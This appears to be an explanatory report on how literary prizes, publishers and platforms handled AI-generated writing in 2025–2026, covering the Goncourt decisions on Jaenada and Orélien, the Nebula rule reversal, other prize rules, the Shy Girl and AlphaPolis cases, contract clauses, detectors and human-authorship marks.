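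Schwartz notes that the question came up because of the Orélien affair. Some coverage, including Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026), made Jaenada's answer sound like a confession. Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) reports that by 7 November he was rejecting claims that he had used AI heavily and calling his use limited and playful.

The ridiculed answer is much like the chatbot's replies in Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, where the novelist uses the machine's words for her own purpose. Jaenada wanted lighter moments in a book about a murder, and the chatbot's silly answer provided one.

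The hidden sentence is different, because readers will take it for Jaenada's prose, as the joke requires. He clearly meant something by including it, as a painter might by gluing a scrap of newspaper to a canvas, but not necessarily what the sentence says. This would hardly matter in most novels, but Jaenada's is about the death of a real woman, and its narrator asks readers to trust what he has found in the archives. A generated sentence about the weather on the quay would be harmless, but one describing what a witness saw would be a serious fault. Readers can't tell which kind it is until Jaenada reveals it or one of them finds it.

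### What the jurors knew

Jaenada told only the Goncourt jurors about the sentence, on the day of the award. Schwartz points out that this leaves open whether they learned of it before or after they voted. By custom the winner joins the jurors at Drouant once they have announced the result, so he may well have told them then.

It matters a good deal whether the jurors knew before they voted. If they did, at least six of them judged a hidden generated sentence compatible with a prize that, in September, had refused to endorse generated text "in any way". If they only found out over lunch, they were not being lenient towards Jaenada when they voted. They would still have had to decide whether the news changed anything, and they let the award stand.

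The jurors may have known much earlier about another way Jaenada used ChatGPT. If the joke about its absurd answer is in the book, as his description suggests, every juror who had read the book carefully knew that he had at least asked a chatbot a question. The Academy apparently saw nothing wrong with that. An objection would have been strange, since novelists have always consulted reference works and the research itself put no generated wording in the book.

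### Are the two decisions inconsistent?

By their own accounts, Jaenada used AI more than Orélien did. Both say they used it for research. Jaenada also took a sentence from it, while Orélien denies that it wrote any of his sentences. If the Academy had believed both writers, their use of AI would have given it no reason to remove Orélien's novel and award the prize to Jaenada's. The Academy therefore treated AI use consistently in the two cases only if it had good reason to disbelieve Orélien.

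If the Academy was right about Orélien's book, AI wrote far more of it than of Jaenada's. One sentence of fifteen words in Jaenada's novel of 150,000 is a hundredth of one per cent of the text, far less even than Kudan's one page in 143. A juror who admired Jaenada's style was almost always admiring something he wrote, whereas if a model composed most of *C'était ça ou mourir*, a juror who admired its style was admiring the model's. Since the Goncourt rewards a work of prose, this seems a good reason to treat the books differently, even if Orélien supplied the whole story from his own experience, as a footballer does for a ghostwriter.

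But the Academy did not draw that line in September. Its conclusion about the novel depended on how much of it was generated, since it called the book "largely" the product of AI, but its message to pupils and prisoners did not mention amount. A pupil who took the message literally would have concluded that even one generated sentence was unacceptable. The decision about Jaenada is consistent with the reason for Orélien's removal but not with the wording of the message.

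Jaenada was more open than Orélien, but he could have been more open still. He answered a direct question in public and described a use that detectors would probably never have found. Orélien's position is harder to defend here, because he had given Boréal repeated assurances that it came to regard as false. But Jaenada was on the same longlist when the Academy removed Orélien's novel, so he had more than five weeks' notice that it objected to generated text. He apparently told the jury only on the day it gave him the prize. An unsuccessful finalist could reasonably complain that he should have told the jurors before the vote, so that they could decide whether his joke mattered.

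The purposes also differ, at least as the Academy understood them. Jaenada wanted a foreign object in his book, and the joke works only because the rest is his. Orélien is accused of replacing his own prose with generated text, which readers accepted as the voice of a novelist who had lived through something similar. A playful motive doesn't excuse everything, and Jaenada's game is easy to forgive mainly because it is so small. If a writer hid fifty generated pages to tease the critics, the jury would still have to ask who wrote them.

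The Academy's case is weakest on proof, because it accepted Jaenada's word and rejected Orélien's. Nobody has independently examined how Jaenada wrote his manuscript, and, as Schwartz observes, we have only his word that his use of ChatGPT was limited. The Academy had some reason to trust him more, because he had volunteered a fact against his own interest, whereas journalists had just shown that Orélien had passed off other people's sentences as his own. But on 25 September the public evidence about Orélien's novel itself consisted mainly of analyses of the text, and AFP reported that the detectors disagreed. This evidence made heavy use of AI plausible, perhaps likely, but did not establish it.

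Boréal's discovery came almost four weeks later, so it can't have contributed to the removal, though it makes the Academy's suspicion more credible. Even if the jury was right, it decided on too little evidence and could have done the same to an innocent writer.

### Screening the other novels, and the rules

On 6 October, the day the Academy announced its second selection, RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reported that all eight remaining novels had been tested with version 4 of Pangram, and called this an unprecedented precaution. Testing the whole list at least treated the remaining writers alike.

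But the test would have been useless for finding Jaenada's sentence. His novel must have been among the eight, since the Academy chose the winner from a shorter list. A generated sentence of fifteen words is a twentieth of a 300-word passage, and a detector that classified the whole passage as human would be right about nearly all of it. The screening could therefore have cleared the whole selection even though the eventual winner contained generated text. It is a reasonable way to look for a novel that a model mostly wrote, but it cannot enforce a rule against all generated wording.

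Alexandre Gefen, a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research centre, told AFP that the Orélien case was the first of its kind in France but would certainly not be the last. The Academy seems to expect more cases too. It justified removing the novel by citing its own role and integrity rather than an existing rule about AI, and on 5 November Schwartz reported that the Academy was preparing to clarify its rules.

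A ban on any generated text would be simple to state, but it would have excluded the novel the Academy had just honoured. If the book quotes the absurd answer as a joke, that too would have broken the ban. A rule against books that are largely AI-generated would fit both decisions of 2026. The Academy would then have to decide how much generated text counts as "largely", and would again need evidence that detectors alone can't provide.

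The rules could also require authors to tell the jury, before the first vote, what they had used AI for. Boréal's experience shows that a writer's assurances may not satisfy even a publisher for long, so a declaration wouldn't prevent every dispute. But it would make clear what the jurors knew when they voted. Jaenada would have had to tell the nine jurors about his joke, but he could still have kept it from everyone else.

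## How prize rules define AI-written work: the Nebula Awards and others

In November 2026 the Académie Goncourt was preparing to clarify its rules on AI. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), an American professional body, had already struggled to do the same. SFWA has given the Nebula Awards since 1965, and its members nominate works and then vote on the finalists. On 19 December 2025, while nominations were coming in, SFWA announced that partly AI-written works could compete, then banned them by the end of the day.

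### Two rules in one day

The first wording, in SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025), made works "wholly written" with language models ineligible. Finalists who had used a model at any point in the writing had to disclose this when they accepted the nomination, and voters would see an explanation of the use on the ballot. SFWA's vice president, Anthony Eichenlaub, summed up much of the thinking behind that year's rules as "Trust the voters". The committees had taken the same approach to poetry, accepting a "poem of any length" because they could not define the border between a poem and a very short story.

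The rule excluded almost nothing because it applied only to work written "wholly" by AI. Shen Yang's prizewinning excerpt in Jiangsu, for which a model supplied even the pen name, would probably have been ineligible, but Shen could have made it eligible by adding a paragraph of his own. The rule therefore left nearly every decision to the voters.

The science fiction writer Jason Sanford, in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules*, objected that this was too late. A partly generated story on the final ballot takes the place of a human-written one. Members can vote against it, but the writer it displaced has still lost the honour of being a finalist. Sanford also thought that appearing on the ballot would legitimise the use of language models, even if the story were labelled.

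The point about lost places is a good one, especially because members would have nominated works before anyone had to disclose AI use. SFWA could have addressed it without a ban by adding a finalist for each one who declared such use. That would not have resolved Sanford's other complaint, because the partly generated stories would still have been Nebula finalists.

SFWA reversed its position within hours, according to Gizmodo's *Nebula Awards Yelled at Until They Completely Ban Use of AI*. *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards*, by SFWA's president, Kate Ristau (2025), printed the old and new texts together. The ban now covered works that language models had written "either wholly or partially". Finalists still had to disclose any use of these models during the writing process, but SFWA would now disqualify the work instead of informing the voters.

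Three days later the board apologised for its approach and wording. SFWA said it had wanted to tell voters about the many ways language models now influence writing, but had "actually made things worse". It asked members and other writers to describe what they were seeing.

The writer Josh Bernoff, in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, criticised the reversal as an immediate retreat. Jane Friedman, in *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process*, called both the outrage and the reversal predictable. She also noted fears of witch hunts and an open letter in which Erin Underwood argued that some uses of AI should not affect eligibility.

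The amendment also made it riskier for writers to disclose AI use. A finalist who admitted asking a chatbot about orbital mechanics might have lost some votes under the first wording, but could be disqualified under the second. SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* apply from the award year that began on 1 January 2025, so the December wording covers stories that writers had finished months earlier.

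### When the search engine uses AI for you

The phrase "at any point during the writing process" could, if read literally, disqualify almost anyone who works online. A search engine may put an AI-generated summary above its results, so a novelist who looks up the boiling point of ammonia may read a model's answer without having asked for one. A word processor may also offer to finish a sentence.

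The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival has the same problem with its 2026 short story contest, which banned tools based on language models that "generate, edit, revise, summarize, or otherwise assist in preparing your submission". Some Caribbean writers welcomed the ban, but Global Voices called it a bit idealistic because an ordinary Google search brings up an AI Overview.

SFWA members asked for help applying the new Nebula rule, according to the association's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026). In February, the association published guidance in its *Advocacy Corner* (2026). Under that guidance, a work is ineligible if a generative model created any of its draft language or the writer pasted in text from one. Asking a model to make a passage more aggressive or more consistent also disqualifies the work. Spellcheck, rule-based editing tools and database searches are generally acceptable.

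The difference between a rule-based tool and a language model is clearer to a programmer than to a writer, who may see the same coloured underline from both. If a draft contains the sentence "The crew was tired and they sleeped", a tool that applies a rule about irregular verbs will suggest "slept". A language model may suggest the same correction, or it may offer "Exhausted, the crew fell asleep", which replaces the writer's phrasing. The writer can't tell which kind of program produced "slept", and it hardly matters. A test based on what the tool changed would be easier to follow than one based on how the tool works.

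SFWA's guidance comes close to such a test when it bans "automated transformation" of language. SFWA also promises to list common writing tools that contain language models and explain how to switch off their AI features. But the guidance does not settle whether a writer may use a chatbot for research. A search engine that displays a generated summary above a list of web pages is partly a database and partly a chatbot, so the permission for database searches does not clearly cover it.

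The guidance also accepts accessibility tools, as long as they do nothing on the banned list. A writer who cannot type may dictate a story, but someone like Elisa Shupe, who used ChatGPT to help compose sentences, would still be ineligible.

### Two reasons for a ban

By 9 February 2026, SFWA had received 1,930 responses to its survey, which was open to the public and not presented as scientifically accurate. The survey's answer options show why people want a ban. One option allows writers to use AI for brainstorming and research, on the grounds that only the words on the page matter. Another rules out every use, on the grounds that companies built the technology through piracy or that it harms the environment and marginalised people.

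These two views call for different rules. A prize meant to honour the person who chose the words needs to exclude generated wording, but it can allow a writer to ask a chatbot about ammonia. If the organisers object to the technology itself, their rules also need to cover AI used for research or for a picture on the jacket.

The Booker Prize Foundation applies a rule about a book's wording to two of its awards. *The Bukhman International Booker Prize 2027 Rules & submissions* (2026) requires a human author and a human translator, and states that "Books that include any text written using Artificial Intelligence technology are not eligible." Requiring a human translator makes sense because the prize divides £100,000 equally between author and translator.

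The word "any" makes this rule much stricter than the Goncourt jury was in 2026. Philippe Jaenada's winning novel contains a sentence by ChatGPT, so the rule would seem to exclude it. But the International Booker judges read books in English, and a human translator could write every word of the English edition. It is unclear from the rule whether the translated sentence would still count as AI-written. Jaenada could avoid the question by telling the translator which sentence to cut.

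The Booker rule would also exclude a novel that used a chatbot's real replies as a chatbot's dialogue, as Rie Kudan's did. The novelist would have to imitate the chatbot instead, which protects the principle that people wrote every word, though readers might not notice any difference. One of SFWA's survey answers allows for using real replies, on the grounds that generated text might sometimes be critical to a story.

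The Booker Prize Foundation's *The Children's Booker Prize 2027 Rules & submissions* (2026) uses the same wording for a prize that also accepts illustrated books and graphic novels. An illustrator can receive half of the £50,000 prize, but the AI clause covers only text. The rules require the illustrator to be alive, which seems to mean a person, but they don't specify what happens if that person used an image generator.

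The Women's Prize Trust (2025) requires a single human author for its fiction prize and excludes books by two or more authors. A novelist who credited a model as co-author would therefore break both rules.

The Deborah Rogers Foundation's *Announcing The Deborah Rogers Award 2027* restricts the use of AI for planning as well as wording, so it covers a plot invented by a model, which a rule about wording alone does not. The award is for a work in progress, and entrants submit 15,000 to 20,000 words that AI must not have "generated or planned, either wholly or in substantial part". A writer who composed every sentence from a model's outline would break this rule but not the Booker's. The words "substantial part" seem to allow a writer to take a name from a model.

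### Two New Zealand book covers

The organisers of the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards disqualified two books from the 2026 fiction prize, worth NZ$65,000, after discovering that the covers used AI-generated images, according to The Independent's *New Zealand's top book award disqualifies two prominent authors over AI artwork*. The books were Stephanie Johnson's story collection *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train*, and nobody accused either author of using AI to write them.

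Johnson had not known that AI was used for her cover, which shows a cat with human teeth. She said that authors typically have very little to do with their books' design, according to a Guardian report that Briefly reposted as *Authors dumped from New Zealand's top book prize*. *Obligate Carnivore* was her 22nd book, and she had written its stories over about twenty years. Her publisher was upset for the authors and the production team, and said that the organisers had introduced the rule after the books were submitted.

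This rule makes some sense as a way to protect illustrators and designers, whose work image generators can replace, but little sense as a rule about authorship, because a cover has no bearing on who wrote the stories. Organisers are entitled to care about illustrators and designers, but the penalty fell on the wrong people, because the publisher controlled the covers and the authors lost their eligibility. The organisers could have asked for a new jacket on future printings, or applied the rule only to books whose covers were designed after they announced it.

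### The Caine Prize and the Canadian awards

The Caine Prize announced new measures on 11 November 2026, the same day it confirmed Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's award. Its full policy took effect when entries for 2027 opened on 23 November. *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software, reports that the policy bars AI-generated text, even if a person has edited or rewritten it, and stories translated by AI. Writers may use spelling and grammar tools.

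The Caine policy's clause about rewriting is stricter than US copyright law, which protects a sentence that a person writes to replace a generated one. Under the policy, a paragraph that began as a model's draft may remain ineligible however much the writer changes it. Rino Takinouchi's "Erinnerung", the corrected ChatGPT story that won a Hoshi prize, would be ineligible. The stricter rule means judges don't have to decide how much rewriting is enough, but it makes a story's eligibility depend on drafts that readers never see.

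Canada's main prizes have left much of the checking for AI use to publishers. According to The Canadian Press' *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* (2026), the Giller Prize and the Writers' Trust, a charity that gives several awards, have policies against AI-written books. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller, said that publishers work closely with their authors and are better placed to know whether they used AI. The Canada Council for the Arts, which administers the Governor General's Literary Awards, was still writing its policy in September 2026, but promised "clear expectations" and hoped to have them ready for the next round.

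Publishers know more than a jury about how a book was written, but often not enough to tell whether the writer used AI. In October, Alana Wilcox of Coach House Books said that the firm asks writers to be upfront about AI-generated material and considers the detection tools unreliable (McGrath, 2026, *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated*). So the prize relies on the publisher, who relies on the writer to disclose it. Even Boréal defended Thélyson Orélien's novel for weeks before finding traces of AI in the files.

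### One novel under five rules

A hypothetical Portuguese author writes a novel about a piano tuner in Lisbon. The author asks a chatbot how tuners worked in the 1920s, takes the hero's surname from the answer, corrects the grammar with an AI tool and keeps one generated paragraph about a storm. An AI model then translates the book into English, and the publisher puts an AI-generated image of a piano on the cover.

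The table treats each use as if it were the only one. The Caine Prize is for short stories and the Deborah Rogers Award is for unfinished books, so their columns assume the same uses in an entry of that kind. A dash means that Entangled Text's summary of the Caine policy does not cover the use.

| Use of AI | Nebula, first wording | Nebula, amended wording and guidance | International Booker 2027 | Caine 2027 | Deborah Rogers 2027 |
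|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research with a chatbot | Requires disclosure | Unclear: allows database searches, but bans models "at any point" | Allows | – | Unclear: might count as planning |
| The hero's surname | Requires disclosure | Bars, if read literally | Unclear: a name may count as "any text" | Unclear: a name may count as generated text | Seems to allow |
| Grammar | Requires disclosure if the tool uses a language model | Allows spellcheck and rule-based tools; bars rewriting by a model | Unclear | Allows | Seems to allow |
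| One generated paragraph | Requires disclosure | Bars | Bars | Bars, even after rewriting | Unclear: hardly a "substantial part", but perhaps not the entrant's "own original work" |
| Translation | Requires disclosure, and may bar as "wholly written" by a model | Seems to bar as "automated transformation" | Bars | Bars | Seems to bar |
| Cover | Outside the wording | Outside the wording | Outside the wording | – | Does not arise |

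The prize rules are clearest about the generated paragraph, although the Hoshi award and the Prix Pascal would accept it. The surname is harder to judge. Read literally, SFWA's guidance would exclude *Genome Tower* from the Nebulas because of the one name that AI apparently supplied, but this sort of use is probably not what angered SFWA's members in December 2025.

SFWA's guidance mentions a possible solution. The Authors Guild, which certifies books as human-written, allows AI use that is *de minimis*, a legal term for something too small to matter. Such an exception would cover the surname, but it might not cover Jaenada's sentence, since a prize's organizers could reasonably decide that a full sentence of prose does matter.

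The machine translation of the Lisbon novel would be irrelevant to a Portuguese prize, because the novelist wrote nearly all of the Portuguese text, but for an English-language prize, the model produced every word the judges read. Bans on AI translation are therefore easier to justify than bans on a borrowed name, even though an author may have used AI for nothing else.

### Who has to declare, and what they have to prove

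Nebula finalists personally declare AI use when they accept the nomination. For the Caine Prize, publishers must make a declaration about AI use for every story they submit, and every shortlisted writer must make another, according to the announcement on the prize's *Press* page. The prize will also give its judges guidance on raising concerns and publish a procedure for investigating them. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reported that these measures were meant to strengthen safeguards against generative AI.

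A publisher's declaration is weaker evidence than a writer's, because the publisher didn't see the writer work. But it gives magazines a reason to ask about AI before they accept a story and to keep their correspondence with the writer. Such records from The Shallow Tales Review helped Kundizeza.

The Booker Prize accepts entries only from publishers, according to the Booker Prize Foundation's *Enter the Booker Prize*. The International Booker also works mainly through publishers. If its judges ask to see a book that nobody entered, the publisher must confirm that it will comply with all the rules. The list of materials for an ordinary entry includes ten copies of the book, a press release and photographs at least 4,000 pixels wide, but no drafts or notes.

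SFWA does not ask for drafts either. It admits that there is no perfect way to tell whether a model wrote part of a work, and says it supports authors' "good faith statements", much as the Commonwealth Foundation relied on its writers' assurances. The Caine Prize might use a detector, but only if the writer consents. This rule stops the prize from testing a writer secretly, but privacy can't be the main reason for it, since the Caine Prize's *HOW TO ENTER* excludes unpublished stories and anybody, including a journalist, can run a published one through Pangram.

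Asking for consent also puts the writer in an awkward position. A writer who refuses, even on principle, may look guilty. If the writer agrees, the prize gets a score that it has itself called insufficient for deciding who wrote a story. The policy would be fairer if the prize promised not to count a refusal against anyone.

The usual penalty is disqualification of the work, but the ways to challenge it differ greatly. A writer who disagrees with the Nebula Awards commissioner can appeal to SFWA's awards rules committee and then to its board. At the International Booker, the chief executive's decision on eligibility is final and the foundation will not correspond about it. This is a poor way to decide whether someone has used AI, because the evidence is often ambiguous and a mistake can damage a writer's reputation, though it is convenient for questions such as whether a book came out before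 30 April. At SFWA, more than an award is at stake, because the organization also does not accept AI-generated works as a qualification for membership.

### Honest and dishonest entrants

The most common objection to strict rules is that they catch only honest people. Suppose ten writers who used AI are about to become Nebula finalists, and six would admit it when asked. Under the first wording, all ten would be on the ballot, six of them with a label. Under the second, SFWA would remove those six, and the four who lied would stay on the ballot without a label.

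The ban still does some good in this example, because six human-written stories can take the vacant places, which greatly weakens Sanford's complaint. But voters know less about the AI-assisted stories that are left, and the four writers who lied face less competition. If three of the six honest writers decide not to disclose their AI use the following year, seven undeclared stories will reach the ballot. The ban may also persuade some writers not to use AI, which would be its greatest benefit, but nobody can count the stories that people wrote differently because of it.

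SFWA's answer is partly that a prize should state what it values, even if it can't catch everyone who breaks its rules. Ristau wrote that the first wording had failed to reflect the association's "deeply held beliefs and values". Prizes also ban plagiarism, and their failure to catch every plagiarist isn't treated as a reason to allow it. The comparison works for a generated chapter but less well for a chatbot's answer about ammonia, because most writers know when they are copying someone's novel but may not know when using a search engine involves a banned use of AI.

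Ellah Wakatama hopes that the Caine Prize's new measures will help writers, publishers and judges approach questions about AI "with confidence". Whether they do depends heavily on what the declarations ask. "Did you use AI?" is so vague that an honest writer might answer yes because of a spellchecker, and a dishonest one could answer no and later claim to have misunderstood. A form could instead ask separately about research, plot, names, editing, wording and translation, and state which answers would disqualify the work. Writers would then know the rule before they started, and anyone who answered falsely would be lying about a specific use of AI. Boréal and Orélien could have used such a form before the book went to press.

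## What publishers did: Shy Girl, AlphaPolis and contract clauses

A form like that is most useful before a publisher buys a book. Hachette, one of the five biggest US trade publishers, and AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher of light novels and manga, each faced suspected or admitted AI use in a book that was already popular.

### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. In it, a man holds a desperate young woman hostage and makes her live as his pet. The book became a minor hit among readers of self-published fiction. Hachette UK published an edition that autumn, and Orbit, a Hachette imprint, planned an American one for spring 2026.

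By then many readers suspected that AI had written it. Futurism reports that the accusations grew on TikTok, and that a Reddit post in January by someone who claimed to be a book editor started a long discussion of the prose. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) adds that readers had complained for months about a lack of depth, but this is weak evidence of AI use because people write many shallow novels too. In March *The New York Times* presented Hachette with what it considered evidence of AI use, and Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one. The newspaper, quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, thought this was the first time a major house had withdrawn a commercial novel for this reason.

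Hachette said it had acted after "a thorough and lengthy review of the text". Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* dates the announcement to the day the reporter got in touch, while The Washington Times (2026) dates the decision to a day later. Hachette maintains that Orbit decided before the article came out, according to *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026). That may well be true, but a lengthy review must have begun before the reporter got in touch, which would mean Hachette kept selling a novel it had doubts about. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew of the online discussions, because online attention is the main reason publishers buy self-published books.

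Ballard denies writing the novel with AI. She told *The New York Times* that someone else had used it while editing the book. *Publishers Weekly* describes this person as a friend who used AI without her knowledge, while the Authors Guild describes them as someone she had hired. Ballard said her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do", and that she could not give details because she was pursuing legal action.

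Dunne reports in *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel 'Shy Girl' over AI allegations* that an AI detector classed the book as 78% AI-generated. Even if that figure is right, it can't show who used the AI. A detector may not distinguish a chapter that an editor put through a language model from one the novelist generated. The manuscript Ballard sent to the editor would be much better evidence. If its sentences differ from the published ones and read like her earlier work, her account becomes far more credible. But if the editor changed most of the book, Ballard would surely have noticed the new sentences when she read it through, though she might not have realized that software had written them.

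Hachette has not explained what its review involved, and the Authors Guild asks whether the publisher gave Ballard a chance to respond. McIlroy believes it did not. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that such decisions tend to reflect the market more than ethical principle, and noted that Hachette became concerned only after readers and reviewers objected. The cancellation is therefore stronger evidence of what Hachette thought it could sell than of who wrote the novel.

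### The AlphaPolis winner

AI use was easier to establish in the AlphaPolis case, because the winning novelist speaks openly of working "in collaboration" with AI. The novel, whose title begins *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" is the Strongest!*, is an isekai, a story about someone transported to another world. It won the grand prize and the readers' award in AlphaPolis's 2025 fantasy contest, and turned out to be mostly AI-generated.

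On 18 November 2025, after the contest, AlphaPolis changed its guidelines to exclude AI-generated works. It then cancelled the novel's print edition and manga under the new guidelines. As with the New Zealand book covers, the rule came after the entry. A publisher is normally free to decide against a book, but an entrant who chose this contest for the chance of publication could fairly object to losing it under a later rule. This author did not object, and described the cancellation as a chance to become "freer and newer".

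It is less clear what happened to the awards. Despite its headline, Aggregoctt's *AI novel that won literature contest has awards taken away* says that the novel will stay listed as a winner. Automaton also reports that AlphaPolis still marks it as a winner and lets people read it on the site. Genko's blog post *AI Isekai Novel Author Wins $3,400 Prize in Contest Sparkling Controversy* (2026) says the author kept the prize money, but Automaton does not mention the money, and no other source confirms this. It is also unclear whether the readers who voted for the novel knew how the author had made it.

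Automaton suggests that AlphaPolis was worried about a flood of generated stories and about rights. The worry about rights would explain why the company dropped the book but left the text online. A publisher that pays for printing and a manga artist wants to be the only one selling the story. If the author's prompts and revisions were not enough for copyright under Japanese law, a rival could reprint the sentences, and AlphaPolis might not learn whether they were protected until a case reached court. One reader who commented on Automaton's article thought the company should have printed the novel anyway and declared the use of AI on the obi, the paper band around a Japanese book. Such a label would have been honest with buyers, but it would not have given AlphaPolis any rights it lacked.

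In September 2025 the company launched an AI proofreading service that looks for typos and misused idioms. It seems to accept AI for correcting a writer's sentences but not for writing them.

### What a writer promises in a contract

Publishers had a legal tool for these cases before language models existed. In a standard contract, the author gives a warranty, a legally binding statement of fact, that the text is their original work. The Authors Guild argues that "original" means the same here as in copyright law and so excludes machine-generated text. If a manuscript contains more than a minimal amount of such text and the author hasn't disclosed it, the publisher may be able to end the contract.

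The Guild adds that a wholly generated plot or cast of characters may also break the warranty. That claim is more doubtful, because a novelist who takes a plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence still has copyright in the sentences. The word "original" can be interpreted in several ways, and Penguin Random House does not rely on it alone. The company was the only one of the five biggest publishers to answer Publishers Weekly's questions, and said it had trained its editors to agree on limits on AI use with authors and illustrators.

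An honest writer can break a warranty. According to the Guild, authors typically promise that their factual claims are accurate to the best of their knowledge, but they promise without that qualification that the book is their own creation. If a novelist's editor secretly runs ten chapters through a language model, the novelist has broken the second promise without knowing it. So even if Ballard is telling the truth, Hachette may have been entitled to cancel, depending on the wording of her contract.

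Newer clauses mention AI by name. The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* offers wording that writers and agents can ask publishers to adopt. One clause requires the author to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript and states that the author "may not include more than [a de minimis/5%] AI-generated text". The brackets let the two sides choose between very different limits. In a 90,000-word novel, 5% is 4,500 words, enough for a whole chapter, while *de minimis* might cover little more than Philippe Jaenada's one sentence. The percentage would be hard to enforce, although it looks more exact, because somebody would have to count the generated words, and a detector that classifies whole passages can't do that reliably.

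The model clauses also bar the publisher from requiring an author to use generative AI, putting the manuscript into a consumer chatbot without written permission, or using AI for substantial editing, though basic spelling and grammar checkers are acceptable. The editing clause would protect a writer from much of what Ballard describes, but only if the editor worked for the publisher. A self-published novelist would need the same promise from whoever edits the book. In its guidance to authors, Hachette separates "operational" uses of AI, which it allows itself, from "creative" ones. It admits that the line can be difficult to draw, and it counts short marketing texts, which people used to write, as operational.

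Clear contract clauses may not be enough to keep AI-generated material out of a book. The married couple who write fantasy as Ilona Andrews had a contract with the publisher Tor that banned generative AI, and the contract for the cover art of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* banned it too. In November 2026 Tor withdrew that cover after confirming that it contained AI-generated material, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI despite no-AI clauses* (2026). The clauses presumably made it easier for Tor to reject the picture, but they didn't help anyone detect the AI material, which two artists had pointed out in Instagram comments. The couple now plan to ask for the project files of all commissioned art, much like asking a novelist for drafts.

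### Drafts and detectors

Literary agents have also begun to ask for drafts. In July 2026 Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won an auction against 13 other publishers for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a first novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas. The two-book deal was reportedly worth more than $2 million. Within hours Falade's agents withdrew the novel. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes them as saying they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed from beginning to end.

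An editor at another house had raised concerns while publishers were still considering the book. Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, told the trade magazine *The Bookseller* that Falade then gave conflicting answers about using AI. Falade denied the accusation on social media, calling himself "Definitely innocent!!!", according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). The sale ended because the agents could no longer vouch for the book, though they did not say they had found that AI wrote it.

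Agents have some reason to set that standard, because publishers buy partly on their word. But a writer who loses a contract for lack of proof is not much better off than one who loses it for cheating, and good drafts may not help. In November 2026 the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a debut novel that publishers in several countries had already bought. In a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted from a newsletter, she explained that the author had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. The author had also said categorically, when O'Keefe took her on, that she had not used AI, which the agency's agreement with its clients prohibits. O'Keefe, who had learned of the concerns at nine o'clock that morning, nevertheless wrote that there was now "a significant question-mark" over the novel.

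Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza had only four drafts, but the Caine Prize spent a month on its review and could also check records kept by other people. Eleven drafts should also get more than a day's review. Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged *Wild Horse Country* when two other detectors did not. Pangram may have been wrong, or the other two may have missed generated text, as less accurate detectors often do. Nobody has announced a finding about the book.

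Some publishers now routinely run detectors on manuscripts. In *100% Human*, the American writer Connell says her publisher put her seventh book through screening software, which she says Hachette requires, and congratulated her on a result of "100% Human". She was relieved, because she had heard of authors whose own writing the software had flagged. Checking every manuscript treats writers alike and lets them respond in private, before a journalist contacts them. However, a clean result cannot rule out text from a model fine-tuned to avoid detection, and the publisher still has to decide what to do when the software flags a manuscript.

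Other publishers base their decisions on disclosure. After Boréal ended its relationship with Thélyson Orélien, the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its spring 2027 edition of his novel. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Rowohlt cited undisclosed use of generative AI. Orélien maintains that AI wrote none of his sentences. A publisher that objects to undisclosed AI use doesn't need to establish how many sentences a model wrote, but it does need to have asked the writer clearly about it beforehand.

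### Amazon's rule for self-published books

Self-published writers give no warranty to a publishing house, but Amazon requires those who use its Kindle Direct Publishing service to report AI-generated text, images and translations when they publish a book or issue a new version. Content counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the author edited it heavily. Authors who created the content themselves and used AI only to edit, refine or check it do not have to report anything.

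Amazon's rule plainly covers Coral Hart's romances, because models draft them. *Shy Girl* is a harder case. If Ballard wrote the novel and an editor used AI to polish it, the rule might treat the result as assisted and require no report, even if the software reworded most of the sentences, because the rule's word "refine" can cover anything from moving a comma to replacing a paragraph.

The rule also does little for readers. When Amazon introduced it in 2023, shoppers did not see the answers authors gave the company. Hart discloses her use of AI where a platform insists on it, but advises other authors to keep quiet about theirs. They can follow that advice and still answer Amazon, as long as only Amazon sees the answer.

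### Marks for human-written books

Few shops label AI-generated books, so some writers and publishers have started to label books written by people. The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

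The mark certifies that human beings wrote the text, apart from a trifling amount. Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows word-level corrections from a spelling or grammar checker, as well as an AI-generated title or index. A book is ineligible if AI rewrote more than a trifling amount of it in full sentences, so the version of *Shy Girl* that Ballard describes could be ineligible and still not have to be reported to Amazon. A novelist may brainstorm with a chatbot only "at a very high level". Using one to develop the plot or characters is against the spirit of the mark, though the formal definition covers only the text. The Guild also forbids authors to put the mark on an AI-generated cover.

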